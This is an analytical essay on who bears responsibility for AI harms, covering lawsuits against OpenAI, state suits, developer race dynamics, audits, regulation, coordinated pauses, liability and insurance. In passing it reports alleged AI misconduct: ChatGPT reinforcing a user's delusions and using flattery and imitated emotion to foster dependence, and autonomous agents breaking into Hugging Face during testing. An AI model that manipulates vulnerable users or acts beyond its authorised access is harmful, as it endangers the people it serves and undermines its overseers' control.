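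In some cases, it is hard to say who is the wrongdoer and who is the victim. In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself. Both estates have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's case proceed alongside hers, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge reasoned that whether the chatbot encouraged self-harm could be a separate question from whether it encouraged harm to others. His estate's claim treats him as a victim of the product, while a misuse framing would count him only as its user.

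### Suits over the product as a whole

In November 2025, seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it rushed the release of GPT-4o and limited safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025). In February 2026, the court coordinated twelve cases, including the Raines', as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior Court* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the original coordination request were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

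Coordination puts the cases before one judge without deciding who is right. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgment because, it says, early filings often leave out relevant facts. Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that four more plaintiffs sued in October 2026, and that the legal organisation behind their suits expects these to join the coordinated proceeding.

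On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They mainly allege that the company told the public its products were safe when they weren't, especially for children. They allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

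*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) summarises the charge as marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable people to serious risks. This charge leaves less room for a misuse defence, because what a user later typed matters less when the question is whether the company misled its customers.

Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge as 8 states allege ChatGPT harms kids* (2026) reports that, beyond compensation, the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties, and the profits OpenAI allegedly made from young users who were harmed. Taking away those profits would directly change the company's incentives. The states also want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, a demand that goes far beyond the injuries in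 the Raine case.

OpenAI replied that no system is perfect, and that it had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* Florida had already sued in June. Oregon sued in November, seeking at least $2 billion in damages and stronger safeguards, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). None of these suits has yet established that OpenAI broke the law.

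### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

The plaintiffs' most encouraging precedent is a social media case in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user and awarded millions of dollars. On June 9, 2026, the trial judge denied the companies' request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

They relied mainly on Section 230, an American law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post, and on the First Amendment, which protects speech. According to the Mondaq commentary, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff, regardless of the content she saw there. The judge also set this case apart from earlier free speech rulings, which concerned how companies select and moderate content.

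This distinction could help the Raines, who also complain about design. Section 230 may be an even weaker defence for a chatbot than for a social network, because the developer's own model writes the answers. But the First Amendment could be a stronger defence, because almost everything a chatbot does consists of words, while a social network's scrolling and notifications are fairly easy to separate from its users' posts. When plaintiffs object that a chatbot is too agreeable, a court may find it hard to say whether they are complaining about design or speech.

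A trial court's order also doesn't bind other judges, and Meta expects to win on appeal. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive similar negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The eight states' suits against OpenAI also include nuisance claims, but states may have legal powers that school districts lack.

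### If every developer would have done the same

The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the Raines' lawyers, argues in its *Litigation Case Study* that the case exposes the harm done as AI companies "race for market dominance". If the race is the cause, a defendant could ask why it alone should pay. Under the replacement test, a company that did only what any rival would have done isn't the main explanation for the harm.

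Rohin Shah was concerned that the word "structural" excuses everyone from blame. In his comment under Krueger's post, he pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that without the word "structural", people would think developers need only be more careful and would overlook the incentives that discourage caution.

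The Boeing case shows that blame and a structural explanation are compatible. In 2020, investigators for the US House of Representatives found that Boeing had been under intense financial pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. That pressure helps explain the company's decisions without excusing them. Most people would say that Boeing could have afforded to resist it.

Courts can find a company negligent even if it followed industry practice. In 1928 two American tugboats each lost a barge in a gale. Neither had a working radio to receive the storm warnings, and most of their competitors carried none. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer therefore can't defeat a negligence claim just by showing that its rivals tested equally little, although their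 practice is evidence of what was feasible.

Some developers make a stronger argument, which is that if they stopped, a less careful rival would build the same system anyway. Anthropic has given a version of this as its reason for working at the frontier. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it, so refusing seems to make the world slightly worse. Williams thought this couldn't settle whether George should take the job, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.

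Even if only the outcome matters, the argument that a rival would otherwise release something worse depends on how likely the rival is to do so. Suppose a developer's system would cause 10 units of harm and a rival's substitute would cause 15. If the rival would certainly release the substitute, building the system prevents 5 units of harm. But if the chance is only 50%, stopping leads to an expected harm of 7.5 units, less than the 10 from building. In this example, the chance of replacement must be above two-thirds for building to reduce expected harm. It would have to be higher if the developer's own progress made its rivals work faster.

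The argument that a developer should join the race to set a better example justifies its presence only if it is more careful than its rivals. The developer can't use the same argument to skip a test because its rivals do.

### Responsibility without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young offered a way to assign responsibility when blaming individuals isn't enough. Her *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) describes Sandy, a single mother who can't find an affordable home within reach of her job. The people she deals with mostly follow the rules and treat her decently, but the housing market and public policy together leave her facing homelessness.

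Young separates liability, which looks back to find who did wrong, from political responsibility, which looks forward. Under political responsibility, everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust structure shares a duty to work with others to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. The duty varies from person to person, and Young suggests that people consider how much power they have over the structure, how much they benefit from it, how strong their interest in changing it is, and how easily they can act together.

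| Consideration | A leading frontier developer | An ordinary subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Sets its own prices and release dates, and can influence rivals and laws | Can cancel, with almost no effect alone |
| Benefit | Revenue, market position and influence | A useful service at a low price |
| Interest in change | Mixed: common rules would make caution cheaper but might cost it its lead | Wants safer products, but may dislike refusals and higher prices |
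| Ability to act together | High, since there are few developers and they already have an industry body | Low, except through consumer groups, unions and elections |

On this account, the developer has a heavy duty. It should support binding safety rules for itself and its rivals, and share what it knows about dangerous failures. A subscriber's duty is much lighter and might amount to backing such rules or joining a campaign for them. This fits the Delphi study, in which experts rated developers well above users. A hospital group or government department that buys thousands of subscriptions falls in between, because it can demand safety tests before it signs a contract.

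Young meant her account to add to liability, so a developer can owe damages for its own defective product and also have a duty to help change the market. A company could make only a token effort at this wider duty, for example by publicly calling for regulation while quietly opposing every specific bill. Young held that people who neglect their political responsibility deserve criticism but not blame. In her foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that when someone fails to carry out a duty, the failure eventually becomes a past wrong for which others can blame them. Nussbaum's view seems more useful here, since a developer that never had to answer for such failures would have little reason to act.

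Young's idea also needs some adjustment to apply to AI. She was concerned with structures that leave some groups open to domination or deprivation while others benefit. A race that endangers everyone, including the people who run it, is reckless but isn't clearly unjust in the same way. Her account fits more easily where the public carries the risk and a few companies collect most of the gains.

### What each framing can hide

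When a company describes a death or a crime as misuse, it can draw attention away from its product and toward the user's history and intentions. This makes it easier to overlook that the company expected such use and decided how its system would respond. The word "misuse" can also make a vulnerable person sound like an offender.

A structural framing can hide individual decisions. Someone approved each release, chose what to test and set the price, and "competition" can become a convenient excuse for choices they could have made differently. The framing can also make a victim's claim seem unimportant, because compensating one family doesn't change the competition between developers.

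Lawsuits favour harms with an identifiable victim and a defendant who can pay, so they are a poor guide to slower or more widely shared harm. But they can force companies to hand over documents that researchers never see. The National Law Review expects plaintiffs to ask for internal safety evaluations, product plans and records of known risks. Those files might show whether a rival's launch date shortened OpenAI's testing, but if the parties settle early, as they did in *Garcia*, the public may never find out.

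## What each framing would fund, regulate and measure first

Legislators and funders can't pay for everything at once, and they have to choose their measures before harm occurs, unlike courts, which rule on individual cases and mostly after the harm. People who worry mainly about malicious users would start with different measures from people who worry mainly about developer incentives.

| | If misuse comes first | If developer incentives come first |
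|---|---|---|
| What to measure | What a model can do for an attacker, and how often its safeguards fail | How long developers test, what they spend on safety, where their income comes from, and their market shares |
| Whom to regulate | Users, and anyone who gives them access to dangerous functions | Developers, when they train, release and price a model |
| Which tools to use first | Capability tests, identity checks, monitoring and police work | Liability, common safety rules, waiting periods and competition policy |
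| What to fund | Testers, investigators and defences for likely victims | Auditors, technically skilled regulators and research on companies' decisions |
| What counts as success | Fewer successful attacks, and less damage from each | Developers that keep their safety measures when a rival speeds up |

### Measuring pressure on a developer

Measurement is much further along for the misuse framing than for the structural one. AISI and developers already publish capability tests and count how often models refuse forbidden requests. Comparable figures on commercial pressure are rare, although an auditor could collect some fairly easily.

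Suppose a developer finishes training a model and tells an auditor that it plans 60 days of tests. A rival launches on day 20, and the developer releases its model on day 35. One shortened schedule proves little, since the early results may have been good. But if over 20 releases the developer cut testing by an average of 15 days after a rival's launch and 2 days otherwise, competition would be a likely cause. The auditor would also have to record which tests the developer dropped, because a company could pad its plans with tests it never needed.

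Spending is easier to report but harder to interpret. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work within a few months, and was moving more than 100 others. Many came from the teams that train its models, so this was a real sacrifice, but the number of staff moved doesn't measure how much safer the models became.

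To measure market concentration, competition authorities square each company's percentage share and add the results. Five developers with 20% each give a total of 2,000. If two of them leave and the other three divide the market equally, the total rises to about 3,300. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, so anyone who fears concentrated power would see the increase as a clear loss.

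Someone who fears a race might welcome having fewer developers, since more teams can raise the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Two people can therefore agree that developer incentives should be addressed first and still want opposite competition policies.

### Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

Independent audits are useful under both framings. An auditor inside a company can check whether its filters stop criminals and whether managers cut a test short to meet a launch date.

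In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made outside evaluators the first step of his plan for slowing AI development. He proposed that every frontier developer give them "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could verify the developer's safety practices, report incidents and examine its training methods. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic promised to provide this access whatever its rivals did, and offered the evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

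An auditor has a reason to please the company that pays it. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative that is hostile to the plan, claims that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Accenture may do the job well, but few firms would readily offend a client paying that much.

The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard,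 and the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, the effect of each is uncertain. Pollution is also much easier to measure than a model's alignment. Still, the result suggests that who chooses and pays auditors strongly affects how truthfully they report.

Incident reports are also useful under both framings. Police and security teams want to know how the last attack worked, and people who study incentives want to know which warnings managers ignored. A company that is the only one to report a near miss may just embarrass itself, so it has good reason to want its rivals to report theirs too.

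Protecting whistleblowers may matter most for developer incentives, because employees often know about overruled doubts that no test can detect. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the financial regulator. In health care, where whistleblowers can receive part of the money the government recovers, the employees' share was 41%. Other differences between industries may explain some of the gap. But an AI researcher with valuable shares in the company stands to lose a lot by speaking out, and a rule against dismissal doesn't compensate for that loss.

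### Restricting access or sharing it

When a model is good at finding security flaws, the two sets of priorities can conflict. Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release and gave it to partners including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia so they could repair flaws first. It added 150 more organisations in June (Fortune, 2026).

Restricting access this way is sensible if the main concern is criminals. But a bank in the group could fix its systems before attackers had a similar model, while a smaller competitor outside it could not. Julie Guirado of the Center for Humane Technology, writing in Persuasion (2026), objects that Anthropic alone decided who got access and what the public needed to know. She adds that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos within weeks anyway. OpenAI made a similar choice when it limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions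 to a small group of testers.

Governments have also restricted access. According to a July report in Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. A government at least answers to voters, but that doesn't help a company that can't get a model it needs for its defences.

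Open release has roughly the opposite effects. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model for anyone to use. It charged about $2 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1. Customers gained a cheap alternative that no American company controlled, but so did criminals, since DeepSeek's safeguards were easy to get past. A developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

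Open release may also speed up the race, because a company whose product becomes free has to build a better one quickly. Concern about developer incentives is therefore a weaker argument for openness than concern about concentrated power.

Anthropic, one of the large developers, says it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", in a statement quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. It did call for action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's.

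A time limit on restrictions would ease the conflict. Restricting a model is most useful while attackers have nothing as good, which may be only months. After that, a restriction does little to stop crime and may mainly protect the companies that have access. A public body could set the conditions for access, let excluded hospitals and small firms appeal, and review each restriction when comparable open models appear.

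### What current rules target

Most existing rules for frontier developers specify dangerous capabilities much more precisely than they address commercial pressure. One California bill in the table proposes a different approach.

| Rule | Legal force | Dangers it covers | What it does about incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way to comply with binding duties in the AI Act | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Asks developers to discourage staff from excessive risk-taking; the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
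| California's SB 53 | Binding | Catastrophes through weapons, serious crimes by AI without human oversight, or loss of control | Protects whistleblowers; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding, with effect from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | A bill | Left largely to private certifiers | Would give certified developers a defence against some injury claims |
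| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | Cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, AI systems that hack | Board oversight and outside auditors |

Of these dangers, weapons and cyberattacks are mostly misuse, while loss of control is not. None of the rules lists race dynamics as a separate danger.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and an assessment of each frontier model. Disclosure can affect incentives indirectly because California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its published framework, which makes it riskier to quietly skip a promised test. But the developer writes the framework, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

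The size of the fines matters too. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act would be about $600 million, while a single violation of SB 53 would cost at most $1 million. The smaller fine would matter little to a company that expects to earn hundreds of millions by launching early. SB 53 also has a more direct structural measure, a plan for a public computing cluster that could help universities and small firms do research without depending on a large company.

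SB 813 addresses incentives most directly. It would reward developers that pay for certification by making them harder to sue. This might encourage good safety work if the certifiers were strict. But if certifiers competed for customers, the most lenient one might attract the most business, and victims would have a weaker claim against its clients.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. The committee could let safety staff bypass managers who are in a hurry. The accord doesn't mention release dates, prices or competition, though it says that "it may make sense to codify these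 steps into laws or regulations".

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. It therefore lacks what made the difference in Gujarat, where someone other than the company appointed the auditor and checked the work. A June 2026 executive order is also voluntary and focuses on external threats and theft by adversaries, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

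Congress has passed no comparable law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, although the White House may resist.

Much then depends on preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal specified preemption in far more detail than measurement methods, thresholds or assessors. If Congress overrode state laws before those details were settled, developers could face weaker rules than they do now. Anthropic would limit preemption to the safety functions that a federal law covers, and Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum in many areas.

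### Punishing use or regulating development

Many people in the technology industry think the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, argued for this in 2024 in his newsletter, *The Batch*. An electric motor can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and he thought it made more sense to regulate those products than the motor. Matt Perault of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made a similar case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). He would enforce existing laws against fraud, discrimination and other harms, and fill any gaps, because he thinks rules on development burden small companies most.

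Developers who favor the misuse framing may profit from lighter rules, but the argument for it has strengths. Fraud is illegal whether a person or an AI wrote the email, so prosecutors don't need a new definition of AI. The approach also doesn't restrict harmless research. It may well be the best place to start for ordinary crimes whose culprits police can find.

The threat of prosecution works less well against culprits out of reach. A foreign intelligence service has little to fear from an American prosecutor, and prison can't deter a terrorist who expects to die. Amodei (2026) argues more generally, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developer chose and how the developer tested them. A law that covers only the attacker leaves out the developer, who could most easily have stopped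 him.

The motor analogy also overlooks that a company running its model on its own computers processes every request, whereas a manufacturer can't see how a motor is used after selling it. Even for machines, regulation can start with a component. The American aviation regulator certifies aircraft engines separately from the aircraft, and the Institute for Security and Technology compares Anthropic's proposal for testing models to that regulator's regime.

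The Hugging Face break-in is an even harder case because it happened during a developer's own test. Supporters of regulating use could answer that OpenAI was using the model and that laws against hacking already apply to companies. But if "use" includes a developer's own experiments, much of the disagreement becomes about whether to intervene before or after the harm. Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation, described earlier, favours intervening before the harm where the damage could exceed what a company can pay.

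The concern about small companies is a good reason to limit such rules to frontier developers, as some laws already do. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that train with a very large amount of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million.

### Agreeing to slow down

Regulating each company separately may not remove the pressure to move fast. On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier developers published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. Willison later counted 1,324 names.

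They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains the difficulty in terms of the two-developer game, saying that no company believes it can slow down alone.

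Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The third is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be checked. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, now that models are capable enough to be worth studying for this purpose.

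The second step may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts normally condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreement to stop developing and releasing models could fall into that category. Even if a judge considered the reasons, safety might not count as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A developer that lost a lawsuit could owe three times the damage it caused.

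*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four ways to arrange a pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. Felstead's analysis suggests that the legally safer voluntary versions are also weaker.

| Design | Legal risk under US competition law | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement | Weak, because rivals can continue |
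| Developers agree to pause together | High | Stronger, if they can verify compliance |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pause | Lower than a direct agreement, but uncertain | Depends on the contracts and on the auditor's access |
| The law requires a pause | Low, since companies are obeying the law | Strongest within the country, if the state enforces it |

Commitments, notifications and penalties make a private agreement more effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that it exists. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that existing exemptions for joint research only partly protect companies. Amodei has suggested that the government issue waivers. Felstead considered legislation the cleanest solution but thought it unlikely in the near term.

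Competition authorities have reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. If the accusation was true, the agreement kept cars dirtier for longer. An antitrust waiver for AI developers should therefore cover agreements to limit capabilities, but not agreements on prices, customers or how little to spend on safety.

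The American Conservative's article goes further and predicts a cartel, with rules that only established companies can afford. Others think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz makes a different objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic hopes its lead will make rivals copy its good practices, but the lead also makes them build faster.

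### How much a waiting period would slow things

By November, Amodei had proposed more specific legislation that would make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security research.

Suppose a developer produces a new generation every 180 days and makes no progress on the next one while it waits. A 14-day wait would slow it by about 7%, and the proposed law would slow it by 25 to 33%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

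A wait is also hard to verify from outside. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express compares the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much like one where an AI is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, which is a strong reason to put them in place first, but China would have to admit them too.

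The same article describes a model of a two-player race in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops only when it comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, and cutting off its supply of chips doesn't change that. If the model is right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with China could achieve more than Amodei's essay suggests, though export controls could still provide more time.

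Nobody has yet tested a coordinated slowdown at the frontier. Felstead notes that a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused. There has been more progress in 2026, with Anthropic starting to work with embedded evaluators and the United States and China setting up a channel for reporting incidents. But there is still no common limit on speed, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in the same month that it postponed its next training run, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

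### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Liability could change a developer's decisions without requiring rivals to agree on anything. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers of advanced AI strictly liable for the harm it causes, and letting courts award extra damages when a small failure reveals a risk of a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

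Suppose a faulty model does $5 million of damage, and investigators find that the same fault had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. Ordinary damages would be $5 million, but the fault also created an expected loss of $100 million. Without extra damages for that risk, the developer would have little financial reason to prevent it. Amodei calls the economic damage from the Hugging Face incident minimal, yet he fears that a more capable swarm of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in harm. The weakness of Weil's method is that a court would have to estimate the expected cost of a disaster that didn't happen.

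Some evidence from other fields suggests that liability prevents harm. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2004) compared American states between 1970 and 1998 and found more traffic deaths where no-fault laws had reduced drivers' liability. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to frontier developers, who make far fewer and more deliberate decisions than drivers do. In the race game, stopping a race took a much larger penalty than preventing one.

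Because a developer may be unable to pay for a disaster, Weil also proposes compulsory insurance. In the earlier example of a possible $10 billion attack, strong safeguards cost $25 million a year more than basic ones and reduce the expected damage from $40 million to $5 million. An insurer that can tell strong safeguards from basic ones could lower its premium by $35 million for a developer with strong ones, which more than covers the extra $25 million.

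But if the insurer charges everyone $40 million because it can't judge their safeguards, a fully insured developer saves money by having none. Cohen and Dehejia also found signs of this problem, since wider insurance cover appeared to increase traffic deaths. An insurer could limit the danger by making developers bear part of each loss and by inspecting them, but it would need the capability and safeguard tests that people worried about misuse already want.

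Compulsory insurance against rare disasters already exists for American nuclear plants. Each operator has to buy about $500 million of private insurance, and after a larger accident all the operators contribute to a common fund of roughly $16 billion. The law limits what they owe beyond that, so the public may have to pay for any further damage. A similar fund would give AI developers a reason to watch one another's safety practices, since each would help pay for a rival's disaster. But with only a few companies contributing, the fund would be small unless each one committed a large share of its assets. Insurers would also have to set the first premiums with almost no record of losses.
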